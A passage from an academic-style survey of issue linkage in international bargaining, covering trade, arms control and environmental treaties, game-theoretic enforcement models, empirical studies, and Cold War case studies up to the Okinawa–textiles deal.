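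In the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, the United States offered to discuss its own protected farm products. Latin American delegations walked out of a meeting in Brussels in 1990, saying they would not negotiate on anything without a substantial farm deal. The next year the head of GATT, Arthur Dunkel, combined all parts of the talks into one draft. Japan eventually ended its ban on rice imports, and the European Union agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20 per cent. When Japan's government ratified the farm agreement, it also passed a $6 billion package for rural areas, much like the internal side payments that Mayer describes.

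Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tests the argument on American farm negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. She combines statistical analysis with case studies of how interest groups responded. An institutionalised link between farm and industrial issues encouraged farm liberalisation in both Japan and Europe.

Her 2001 working paper describes an earlier version of the study in detail. It covers 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the European Union, counting talks on each commodity as a separate case. Davis scored the link between farm and other issues from 0 to 3:

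- **0:** talks on farm products alone
- **1:** talks that covered several sectors but tied them together only loosely
- **2:** the Tokyo Round
- **3:** the Uruguay Round, and legal complaints that covered both farm and industrial goods

She classed each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation, and controlled for other influences such as American threats, government budgets and the strength of Japan's ruling party. An institutionalised link between issues made major liberalisation much more likely.

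These results are fairly strong evidence for linkage, because farm lobbies are among the hardest opponents to overcome. But about 47 of the 270 cases in the working paper come from the Uruguay Round, where governments negotiated them at the same time and under the same pressures. Anything else that made governments more willing to reform farm policy in those years could be mistaken for an effect of the link. The case studies in the 2004 article help with this problem because they examine whether the link changed which groups lobbied.

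The working paper also shows that governments can open farm markets without a package deal. A legal ruling against a policy was the most important factor in negotiations with Japan, though it had no significant effect on Europe. Japan enlarged its beef quota in the Tokyo Round and in later talks with the United States, but did not agree to end it until 1988, during a GATT legal dispute.

### Why packages fail

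Large packages take a long time to negotiate. The Uruguay Round had 15 negotiating groups and lasted more than seven years. Negotiators with 15 issues have 105 possible pairs to trade against each other, compared with three pairs when there are three issues. Sebenius warns that complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the need for more information can spoil a package that looks good in theory.

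Each new issue may also bring in more groups that can block the deal, so linkage helps only if it wins over enough opponents to make up for the ones it adds. If five groups decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a package, the chance that all accept is 59 per cent. With ten groups, it falls to 35 per cent.

Putnam points out that the group most interested in an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. When the American government prepared for the Law of the Sea talks, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If each department set the country's position on its own issue, other countries would almost certainly reject the combined position. The chief negotiator therefore has to be able to give up something one department regards as essential.

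In Urpelainen's model, linkage cannot make either state worse off when only two are cooperating. With more than two states, a package can harm some of them unless a rule requires unanimous consent.

Linkage also gives governments a reason to invent demands. If A will offer something for each concession, B can pretend to care about keeping its tariff on A's timber, then offer to drop the tariff in return for something valuable. A government that suspects this may also stop believing real objections and refuse to offer enough to overcome them. Invented demands can also become real ones. In 1973 Henry Kissinger backed a new American cruise missile partly as a bargaining chip for arms talks with Moscow, but the armed forces came to value it and resisted limits on it.

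Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that linkage can sometimes create an agreement that both sides prefer to conflict. But offering a link during a crisis can also be risky. James Morrow (1992), in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining*, argues that the other side may take the offer as a sign of weak resolve.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A would fight if B stood firm. A proposes a trade across two issues that is worth 4 to B. Standing firm is worth 8 to B if A backs down and −6 if A fights, an average of 1, so B should accept the trade.

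But the proposal itself may change B's estimate. If governments unwilling to fight propose such trades 60 per cent of the time, and governments willing to fight do so 20 per cent of the time, B should lower its estimate of the chance that A would fight to 25 per cent. Standing firm is then worth 4.5 on average, so B rejects the trade. If A was in fact willing to fight, the two sides go to war even though both would have been better off with the trade.

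This difficulty should be smaller in a negotiation like the Uruguay Round. The rules already require every government to bargain over a package, so a government that proposes an exchange across issues reveals little about its resolve. A mediator could help in the same way by suggesting the exchange.

### Exchanges and threats

A stronger government can use a threat to impose a deal that the other side would refuse if it were offered as an exchange. Suppose A wants B to open its food market, which would leave B worse off by 2. A can offer to open its own car market in exchange, as before, or threaten to end an existing arrangement that is worth 4 to B.

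| A's approach | B's result if it agrees | B's result if it refuses | B's result if A had never raised the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers access to A's car market | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Threatens to end an arrangement worth 4 to B | −2 | −4 | 0 |

B should agree in both cases if it believes A. But the threat leaves B worse off than if there had been no talks, so B has a reason to resent the agreement even while it complies.

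Under either agreement, B could save 2 by secretly keeping its food market closed. After an exchange, B would lose 4 if A found out and the deal collapsed, and B's carmakers have a stake in preventing that. After a threat, B would prefer that the deal collapse, as long as A did not carry out the punishment, so it has good reason to comply only on paper, delay, or look for other partners to weaken the threat.

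American threats over farm trade have had mixed results. In 1992 the United States threatened to put prohibitive duties on European wine and wheat products, and the European Union agreed to cut its oilseed subsidies. But American threats did not end Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef or its preferences for certain banana exporters. Davis argues in her working paper that people tend to see a demand from one foreign government as bullying, which increases opposition to it. A ruling by a neutral panel makes the same concession easier to defend.

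Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, argues that theories of linkage have focused too much on bargains between equals, and that a stronger state can often present a weaker ally with a take-it-or-leave-it package. For example, President Nixon wanted Japan to restrict its textile exports, and he tied this to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945.

Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised Nixon a textile agreement but, as Putnam notes, could not deliver it. Japanese textile companies then offered weaker limits of their own, which Nixon rejected. Japan accepted stricter limits in October 1971, after Washington threatened to impose quotas itself, and regained Okinawa the following May. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, whose textile exports also worried American producers, but he chose not to link trade with security there.

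The threat of quotas was plainly coercive, but the link to Okinawa is harder to classify. Nixon was offering an exchange if Japan had no reason to expect the islands back soon, but he was threatening to withhold them if Japanese leaders believed the United States already owed them Okinawa. Two governments may disagree about what each was entitled to before the talks began, so one can feel coerced by a package that the other considers a fair trade.

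## How does linkage help enforce a deal?

A government that has signed a package deal may still gain by breaking part of it. Enforcement linkage can deter this only if the government would lose more if cooperation ended on all the linked issues than it would gain by cheating.

### When a repeated deal holds

Suppose two governments play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs T, R, P and S as before. Each cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. A payoff of 1 is worth d today if it comes next period, d² if it comes the period after, and so on. A government has a low d if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

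A government that cheats gains T − R once. From the next period on it receives P instead of R, so it loses R − P every time. Those losses are worth (d + d² + d³ + …) × (R − P) today, and the series in brackets adds up to d/(1 − d). Cooperation therefore holds if

d/(1 − d) × (R − P) ≥ T − R.

Enforcement slack is the amount by which the value of future cooperation exceeds the temptation to cheat. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, shows how governments can use slack on one issue to enforce cooperation on another.

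If d is 0.6, future losses count 1.5 times, since 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

| | R − P | Value of future cooperation | Temptation (T − R) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Issue 2 alone | 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Both, linked | 6 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Both, linked, with a temptation of 7 on issue 2 | 6 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Linkage can help enforce a deal by making a breach on either issue end cooperation on both. In a two-issue example, cooperation on issue 1 holds by itself, but cooperation on issue 2 does not. When the issues are linked, a party that cheats loses 9 and gains at most 8, so cooperation holds on both.

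If the temptation on issue 2 rises to 7, the linked deal fails and the governments lose cooperation on issue 1 as well. A government that cheated only on issue 2 would gain 7 and lose 9, but if it cheated on both issues it would gain 10 and still lose only 9, so it would cheat on both. The negotiators would do better to leave issue 2 out, or to weaken its terms until the temptation falls to 6.

### Firms that meet in several markets

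McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed that players in several prisoner's dilemmas at once could cooperate in games where cooperation would not be rational in isolation. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when contact across markets helps firms keep prices high. For instance, if an airline cuts fares on one route, its rival may cut fares on every route they share.

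*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates their result with two firms that sell the same product. In one market, the next period has a weight of d, and the firms can keep prices high if d is at least 0.5. In another, the weight is d², so d must be at least 0.707. If the firms link the markets, the condition becomes d + d² ≥ 1, which holds when d is at least 0.618. Firms with a d of 0.65 could therefore collude in both markets, although the second would have stayed competitive without the link.

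Bernheim and Whinston also found that there is nothing to gain from linking identical markets, which they called an "irrelevance result". In the example above, linking two copies of issue 2 would double the value of future cooperation to 6 and the temptation to 10, so the deal would still fail. A deal on issue 1 would hold without being linked to a second copy. Vaaßen summarises a more general version of this result by Giovanni Maggi, in which none of the three kinds of linkage is worthwhile if issues neither differ nor affect each other.

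### Other countries and voters at home

Slack can also come from other relationships. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) models "player linkage", in which third parties help punish a cheat. If country A breaks a promise to B, it may also lose the cooperation of C. That risk could keep A to its agreement with B even if B has little cooperation of its own to withdraw.

Lohmann then combines the two ideas to link international agreements with domestic politics. A government that breaks a promise abroad may lose cooperation at home, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a government may keep a trade treaty it would like to break because it fears that investors would otherwise stop trusting its economic promises. In her terms, a credibility surplus at one level makes up for a credibility deficit at the other.

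The connection can also do harm, because a domestic quarrel may bring down a working treaty. Lohmann identifies conditions under which governments are better off separating the two. The last row of the table may show one such case, where the combined temptation exceeds the combined value of future cooperation.

### When the issues affect each other

The example adds the two issues together, but a government's success on one may change how much it values success on the other. In Spagnolo's model, issues are substitutes if a good result on one makes a good result on the other less valuable. For example, a government that needs one economic success before an election may care less about a second. It then gains less from cheating on both issues than the two separate gains combined, and loses more when cooperation ends on both than the two separate losses combined. If the gain in the original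 linked deal fell from 8 to 7 and the loss rose from 9 to 10, slack would increase from 1 to 3.

Firms can benefit in the same way. According to *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, taxes and managers' pay schemes tend to make each extra unit of profit worth less to a firm than the last. Contact across markets then always makes collusion easier, and it may sustain collusion in every market even if the firms could not collude in any one market alone.

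Two issues are complements if success on one makes success on the other more valuable, so cheating on both at once is especially tempting. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, an earlier version of Spagnolo's argument, held that linkage makes agreements on complements harder to enforce. His 2001 paper revises this. A government that controls both policies can break two separate treaties at the same time, so separating the treaties does not remove the temptation.

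Delegation might prevent a government from breaching both agreements at once. If an independent central bank sets monetary policy and a separate agency sets tariffs, neither can breach both. In the last row of the table, the linked deal failed only because a government could gain 10 by cheating on both issues. If separate agencies controlled them, the largest gain from a single breach would be 7 and the loss would still be 9, so the deal would hold. Spagnolo therefore favours combining delegation with linkage where possible. He finds that linkage may do harm if the issues are complements with similar amounts of slack and linking them makes delegation impossible.

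The government must also be unable to overrule its agencies when it wants to cheat. In Spagnolo's model, a law that requires parliament to debate and approve any change to an agency's mandate is enough. Such a law may not restrain a government with a loyal majority in parliament.

In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) asks whether linking tariffs to taxes on cross-border pollution strengthens both agreements or strengthens one at the expense of the other. Suppose tariffs are close to the level best for both countries, while pollution taxes are far too low. If the two policies do not affect each other, linkage produces higher pollution taxes but also higher tariffs. The governments relax the trade agreement a little, which makes it less tempting to break, and use the threat of a trade war to support the environmental one. Both countries may benefit overall,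 but their exporters lose and may be able to block the linkage.

Linkage can improve both agreements if a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more worthwhile. A cheating government wants to raise its tariff and cut its pollution tax, but the higher tariff makes the tax cut less attractive, so the government gains less from both breaches together than the sum of what it would gain from each alone. Limão calls such policies strategic complements. The term sounds like the opposite of Spagnolo's condition, but the two are compatible because Limão is describing how one policy changes the benefit of another, while Spagnolo is describing how governments value results. In both models, linkage strengthens enforcement when cheating on everything at once is less rewarding than the sum of the gains from cheating on each issue separately.

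Limão's condition is fairly demanding, since the pollution has to cross borders, governments have to care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports must not be too powerful. He thinks linkage is unlikely to create enforcement power in poor countries that give little weight to pollution. There is some laboratory evidence for the less favourable case in a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason, which Limão cites. Linking two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

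### What mistakes do to a linked deal

These calculations assume that each government can see accurately what the other has done. Suppose instead that both governments keep their promises, but in each period there is a 10 per cent chance that cooperation on a given issue is misread as a breach. If mistakes on the two issues are independent, the chance that neither is misread is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. A linked pair therefore has a 19 per cent chance of breaking down in each period.

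| Outcome in one period | Issues kept separate | Issues linked |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 81% | 81% |
| Only one survives | 18% | 0% |
| Both break down | 1% | 19% |

Under linkage, each mistake ends cooperation on both issues, although mistakes are no more common. Thomas gives a similar example of firms that cannot tell whether a fall in sales comes from weak demand or a rival's secret price cut. If each market has a 1/4 chance of weak demand, linking the markets raises the chance that collusion collapses in both from 1/16 to 7/16.

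Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because a government that expects the deal to collapse by accident has less to lose by breaking it. In the original linked deal, the weight on future cooperation falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.81, or 0.486. The multiplier drops from 1.5 to about 0.95, so future cooperation is worth about 5.7, less than the temptation of 8. Both governments would now prefer to cheat, even if the other side always notices a real breach. Issue 1 would still hold by itself, since future cooperation on it would be worth 4.7, more than the temptation of 3.

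The linked deal in this example can survive only if the chance of misreading each issue is below about 2.4 per cent. Confidence-building measures, such as inspections and a hotline for asking questions, could lower that chance. If they cut it from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the linked deal would break down about 4 per cent of the time and neither government would gain by cheating.

### Why many treaties keep retaliation within their own subject

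Governments often avoid linkage even though many of the models favour it. Spagnolo notes that governments have separate treaties on trade, money, defence and the environment, with separate environmental treaties even for ozone-depleting chemicals and whales. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government that wins a dispute should retaliate first in the sector where the breach occurred. It may turn to another sector, or another WTO agreement, only if this would be impracticable or ineffective. Members may not use trade sanctions to enforce non-WTO agreements.

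Spagnolo concludes that limits on retaliation can only reduce welfare in his model. But he assumes complete information and no administrative costs, so the model leaves out the danger that a mistake will spread from one issue to another. A wrongful accusation over steel does less damage if it cannot also end cooperation on patents. Limits on retaliation also protect industries outside a dispute, which may be an equally important reason to have them.

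The WTO allows some linkage when a country has no effective way to retaliate within the same subject. Ecuador won a case against the European Union's banana rules, but taxing European goods would have hurt Ecuador's economy more than Europe's. In 2000 the WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend some of its obligations to protect European intellectual property. Ecuador never did so, and the two sides settled the following year. The threat may have helped, but the United States was already imposing trade sanctions on Europe over the same rules.

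Supporters of linkage can reply that a breach does not have to end cooperation for good. Spagnolo says his results would change little if punishments lasted for a limited time. In the worked example without mistakes, two periods of punishment are enough to protect issue 1, because the cheat loses 4 × (0.6 + 0.36), or 3.84, and gains only 3. The linked deal needs five periods of punishment on both issues because it has less slack relative to the temptation.

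Shorter punishments make mistakes much less harmful where there is enough slack. If there is a 10 per cent chance of misreading in each period and every apparent breach leads to two periods of punishment, the governments still cooperate on issue 1 about five-sixths of the time. But a shorter punishment cannot sustain the linked deal at that error rate, because even a permanent one is too weak to deter cheating.

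Governments could also react gently to an apparent breach on one issue and harshly to apparent breaches on both. Honest governments would rarely suffer the harsh punishment, because the chance of misreading both issues at once is only 1 per cent. But a government could then cheat on one issue and blame bad luck. Thomas finds that this is why such a scheme does not help firms if each market has too little uncertainty. He also finds that firms may gain nothing by linking a market where they see everything with one where they do not, even though the first has plenty of slack. Adding up slack, as in the table, can therefore exaggerate what linkage achieves when information is poor.

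### Persuading outsiders to join

Enforcement linkage punishes countries for breaking a promise, so it doesn't work on a country that never signs an environmental treaty. Participation linkage puts pressure on these countries to join by combining a benefit that nobody can be denied, such as a cleaner atmosphere, with one that members can keep to themselves, such as trade.

The threat becomes stronger as more countries join. Suppose staying out of a treaty saves a country 3, but losing trade with each member costs it 0.2. With 10 members, the country gains by staying out, because the lost trade costs only 2. With 20 members, the lost trade costs 4, so it is better off joining. The loss equals the saving at 15 members. The choice becomes much like an assurance game, since each country wants to join if it expects enough others to do so. A treaty with few members may never reach that point, particularly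 as each member would have to give up trade with most of the world.

The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, had ratified it. The parties banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and later banned exports to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

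The restrictions gave countries that relied on imported chemicals a strong reason to join. They also made it less profitable for manufacturers to move to a country outside the treaty and sell to treaty members. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009, so no countries are left to exclude.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade restrictions. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the fund for developing countries. Manufacturers were also finding substitutes, and rich countries had good reasons to protect the ozone layer whatever others did. The restrictions probably helped most with smaller countries that depended on members for supplies. The legal position of the restrictions was also uncertain. Limão notes that some of them conflicted with world trade rules, and the European Commission worried about what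 would happen if a country used them against a WTO member that had not signed, though no government ever brought such a case.

Models of participation linkage often give encouraging results. In a numerical model of trade and pollution, Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements and Trading Blocks*, find that stable agreements are larger and reduce emissions more when trade and environmental policies interact. Vaaßen reports that in William Nordhaus's model of a climate club, even small trade penalties can support a large coalition. But she notes Maggi's criticism that Nordhaus does not fully explain how governments choose the penalties, so his model cannot show how linkage would affect cooperation on trade.

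Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, examine that possible loss when an environmental treaty is linked to an agreement on sharing research. Suppose three of ten countries would sign the environmental treaty alone and all ten would sign the research agreement alone, but only six would sign the two together. Linkage would add three countries to the environmental treaty but remove four from the research agreement. The ten might therefore refuse to link the issues.

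Forcing countries to accept both issues or neither can also make a worldwide agreement unstable. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, distinguish between letting countries negotiate over several issues and forbidding them to make a deal on one issue alone, which they call a tie-in. In their examples with three countries, a tie-in tends to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with trade and outsiders can easily benefit from other countries' efforts. It can do harm when the environmental rules are expensive and outsiders gain little from a partial agreement. A country may then prefer to stay out of everything. Without the tie-in, the others could respond to its departure with a narrower deal, and the prospect of that response may have kept it in.

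The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this danger because its restrictions were narrow. A country that stayed out lost access to the chemicals and to markets for certain products, but could still trade in everything else. A climate club that taxed all imports from outsiders would put more pressure on them to join, but its members would lose more trade if many countries stayed out.

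## Does the record show that linkage works?

The best direct evidence that linkage helps governments reach agreement comes from negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Governments in these talks sometimes also offered each other trade terms. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared talks with and without such offers and found that the offers substantially increased the probability of agreement. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

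### Why failed talks matter

Lists of alliances normally contain only the treaties that governments signed. A researcher using such a list cannot tell whether trade offers helped, because every negotiation on it succeeded. Poast therefore collected data on failed alliance talks and added them to an existing database of treaties. He also counted a negotiation among several states as one case, because splitting talks among four states into six pairs would have made one success or failure look like six.

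Failure is common in economic talks too. Konken and Lee (2020) found in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* that 33 per cent of the investment treaty negotiations begun by the United States and Canada failed, compared with 50 per cent of their trade agreement negotiations. A poster on the same research, *What Can We Learn from Failed Negotiations?*, gives a reason to expect this difference. Investment treaties follow a rigid template, while trade agreements cover more issues and may include several countries. The figures fit the warning that large packages are hard to finish, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the number of issues and how much to the number of countries.

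Poast estimated the effect of trade offers by matching each negotiation that included an offer with a similar one that did not. This method works well when researchers can measure what makes agreement likely, but it fails if governments tend to offer trade terms when they privately know that a deal is close.

Suppose half of all talks are close to agreement and half are not, and that trade offers have no effect at all.

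| | Talks close to agreement | Other talks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a government offers trade terms | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of agreement, with or without an offer | 90% | 30% |

Talks with an offer would then succeed 78 per cent of the time and talks without one 42 per cent, a gap of 36 percentage points, which is as large as the effect in Poast's dissertation. But the hidden cause has to be strong to produce a gap this large. If governments made offers in 60 per cent of the close talks and 40 per cent of the others, the gap would be only 12 points.

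Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, suggests what such a cause might be. According to *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), he found that alliance talks are more likely to succeed when the participants have compatible war plans. States that agree on whom to fight, and how, might also be more willing to discuss trade. Tongfi Kim, one of the reviewers, points out that a state desperate for an alliance will make more concessions of every kind, so its trade offer may be only one of several reasons for the agreement.

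Poast's method could also underestimate the effect of linkage, if governments mostly add trade terms when an alliance is hard to agree on. In Musgrave's account, which draws on research by Christina Davis, Britain and Japan, for example, had enough reason to form an alliance in 1902 without a trade deal, and they did not link the two. By 1910 Japan was planning higher tariffs on British goods, but it also wanted British support for its position in Korea and Manchuria. In 1911 Japan gave British exporters better terms, and the two countries renewed the alliance.

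Trade offers did not help in every period. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found no positive effect on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859. Governments may have had less to offer then. In 1860, Britain and France signed a major treaty lowering tariffs, and a network of similar treaties soon followed, which gave European governments more experience of bargaining over trade.

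### Are linked alliances kept?

*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) tests whether linkage also makes allies keep their promises. It examines buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. A buffer state is likely to be invaded, so defending it is dangerous and its allies have good reason to abandon it.

Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than other allied buffer states. They were also invaded or occupied less often, and third parties attacked them less often. Poast concludes that if linkage can make promises credible in such difficult conditions, it should do so almost anywhere.

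That conclusion is probably too broad. An ally may grant trade terms mainly to the buffer states it values most and would defend anyway. Potential attackers might recognise this and stay away, leaving the ally fewer occasions to break its promise. The results fit the theory of enforcement linkage, since an ally that abandons a buffer state may also lose trade with that state. But they cannot show how much of the difference the trade provisions caused.

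### Newer evidence from trade agreements

Recent research on trade and the environment measures more directly whether governments carry out linked promises. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements*, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2021) used satellite estimates of forest loss to study agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2014, some of which required members to protect forests or biodiversity. They estimated how likely each agreement was to contain such a requirement, then compared agreements that had one with similar agreements that did not.

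Annual forest loss rose by 23 per cent after agreements without forest protection requirements. The requirements offset the whole increase, mostly in tropical developing countries. Farming seems to explain much of the difference. The harvested area grew by 5 per cent after agreements without the requirements and did not grow after those with them. Farm output still rose somewhat under the protective agreements, so farmers may have produced more on the land they already had.

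It is less clear that the threat of trade penalties produced these results. Some agreements have special procedures for settling environmental disputes, but Abman and colleagues found them no more effective than the agreements' general procedures. Agreements may also help governments enforce their own laws. The agreement between the United States and Peru, for example, required Peru to give a government office the authority and staff to investigate breaches of the country's forest laws.

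Governments that sign forest rules may already have intended to protect their forests. The matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and in the version published in 2024, Abman and colleagues more cautiously call their evidence "plausibly causal". Brandi and Schwab, in *Environmental outcomes in agriculture*, similarly report that trade agreements with more environmental provisions on farming are associated with lower greenhouse gas emissions from farms, partly because members adopt stricter domestic rules.

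These studies examine whether governments keep environmental promises after signing them. They do not show that the promises made the trade agreements possible. American governments have added environmental rules to trade agreements partly to win over domestic environmental groups, with uneven results. *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, by Lee, examines the positions of 32 such groups between 2002 and 2023. Groups with extensive ties to international environmental organisations tended to support linkage, because those organisations could help them detect violations and press for enforcement. Groups without such ties tended to oppose it, even when the agreement had strong enforcement rules on paper. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth, for instance, would not formally endorse the agreement with Peru.

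Lee's results support the argument in Davis's work on farm trade that a link works only if it is credible to the groups it is supposed to win over. They also suggest that a clause allowing trade penalties may not be enough, since somebody has to gather the evidence and persuade a government to act on it.

The statistical evidence on whether threats work is mixed. Musgrave cites research by Michael Tomz that found little support for the idea that creditors make governments repay their debts by threatening trade retaliation.

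### Five well-known attempts

Case studies can show why a link succeeded or failed, which averages over many negotiations tend to hide. The five cases below are famous partly because they were controversial, so they are a poor guide to how often linkage works.

| Case | Exchange or threat | Was the link explicit? | Who could deliver the benefit? | What did the other side do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
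| Kissinger and Soviet conduct, 1969–76 | Both | In principle, but with vague terms | The president on arms talks, Congress on tariffs | Signed arms agreements but kept supporting its allies in wars |
| Jackson-Vanik, 1975 | Threat to withhold promised trade terms | Yes, in a public law | Congress, which let the president grant waivers | Rejected the trade agreement; emigration fell, then rose |
| SALT II, 1980 | Punishment after the event | No firm threat in advance | The Senate | Stayed in Afghanistan |
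| Okinawa and textiles, 1969–71 | Exchange, later backed by threats | Yes, but secretly | Nixon, with the Senate's consent | Promised limits in 1969 and accepted them in 1971 |
| Kyoto and the WTO, 2004 | Exchange | Not officially | The EU for its own support, all members for entry | Ratified within six months |

### Kissinger and Soviet conduct

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet Union wanted to start talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, delayed the talks, hoping Moscow would first help with the Middle East and Vietnam. Nixon told senior officials that Soviet leaders could not expect cooperation in one area while they sought advantage through tension in another.

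Moscow did not give Nixon the help he wanted on Vietnam. He had tried to withhold arms talks, but many people in Congress, the American government and allied countries were eager for them, and the talks opened that November.

A more specific link in Berlin worked better. In August 1970 West Germany signed a treaty with Moscow accepting Europe's postwar borders, but made clear that it would not ratify the treaty without a satisfactory agreement on West Berlin. Kissinger supported this position. The Soviet Union and the Western powers signed a Berlin agreement in September 1971, but Moscow kept it from taking effect until West Germany had ratified the border treaty. Both agreements took effect in June 1972. Each side knew exactly what it would receive and could hold back its own concession until the other acted.

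Supporters of Kissinger's broader policy can point to the Moscow summit of May 1972. Two weeks beforehand, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. Brezhnev went ahead with the meeting, perhaps because he had too much to lose by cancelling it, and signed two arms control agreements. But the Soviet Union kept arming North Vietnam.

The policy did not prevent Soviet intervention in Angola either. In 1975 Moscow sent weapons there and helped to transport Cuban troops. Kissinger warned that relations would suffer, but President Ford said in January 1976 that he would not stop grain sales, because doing so would hurt American farmers. Congress blocked further covert aid to the Angolan groups opposing Moscow's ally. Soviet leaders therefore had little reason to expect a serious penalty. The United States had also lost some leverage earlier, when a dispute over emigration wrecked its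 trade agreement with Moscow.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

In October 1972 the Nixon administration agreed to charge the same tariffs on Soviet goods as on goods from most other countries. Two months earlier, the Soviet government had imposed a heavy tax on emigrants with higher education, which fell mainly on Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Their amendment became law in January 1975.

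The approximate number of Jews leaving the Soviet Union each year changed a great deal before and after the law.

| Year | Emigrants | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Relations with Washington were improving |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress was considering the amendment, and Moscow stopped collecting the tax |
| 1974 | 21,000 | American officials and Jackson negotiated over the terms |
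| 1975 | 13,000 | The amendment became law, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement |
| 1979 | 51,000 | The two countries signed SALT II |
| 1981 | 9,000 | Relations had collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1986 | 900 | Gorbachev's reforms had barely begun |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Gorbachev had eased emigration |

The threat may have helped while Congress was still considering it. Moscow had reason to make concessions in 1973, and it dropped the tax. In 1974 it privately indicated that it would treat applicants more leniently. Jackson then announced that he expected at least 60,000 people a year to leave, and the Soviet foreign minister denied agreeing to any such figure.

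Congress also capped new government credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. Soviet leaders would thus have had to concede more, by accepting a humiliating public condition, for a smaller reward than they had expected, so the package was no longer worth accepting.

The law stayed in place while emigration rose to 51,000, fell to 900 and rose again, so the law alone cannot explain the changes. Emigration was generally higher when Soviet leaders hoped for better relations with the United States. It peaked in 1979, when they wanted the Senate to approve SALT II and Congress was discussing whether to relax the trade restrictions. It was low in the mid-1980s, when they had little American goodwill left to protect.

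Romania responded differently to the same amendment. It had received normal tariffs in 1975 under a waiver that the president had to renew every year. In 1982 it introduced its own education tax on emigrants. President Reagan announced in March 1983 that he would end the tariff treatment, and Romania agreed not to collect the tax. Unlike the Soviet Union, Romania already had the benefit and knew what it had to do to keep it. The leverage ended in 1988, when the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave up the tariff treatment because he resented American pressure over human rights.

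### SALT II and Afghanistan

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It set equal ceilings on American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. He also restricted grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

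SALT II was a weak deterrent because Soviet leaders could not count on the Senate to approve it. Many senators opposed the treaty before the invasion, and a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba that autumn had made approval even harder. Carter's government had also been divided over linkage. His Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, wanted to protect arms control from other disputes, so Soviet leaders had no clear warning that an invasion would end the treaty's chances.

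Enforcement linkage works only if the potential loss is larger than the gain from misconduct, and in the case of Afghanistan it was probably smaller. Soviet leaders feared losing a communist government on their border, and SALT II had already become less valuable to them. The grain restrictions added less pressure than Carter hoped because Argentina and other exporters sold Moscow more, and Reagan lifted them in 1981. Soviet troops did not finish leaving Afghanistan until 1989.

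The United States and the Soviet Union kept roughly to the SALT II limits for several years without ratifying the treaty, until the United States deliberately exceeded one limit in November 1986. Each side could monitor much of the other's force by satellite and preferred some limits to none. The arms limits could largely hold on their own, but they were not enough to change Soviet policy in Afghanistan.

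### Okinawa and Japanese textiles

Nixon's link between Okinawa and textiles eventually produced the export limits he wanted. Musgrave uses White House tapes and telephone transcripts to show that Nixon decided on the link around May 1969, after his advisers concluded that Japan would not give way on either issue separately. Kissinger and Kei Wakaizumi, a private envoy of Prime Minister Sato, then planned the leaders' November summit in coded telephone calls, down to the order in which each leader would make and reject proposals.

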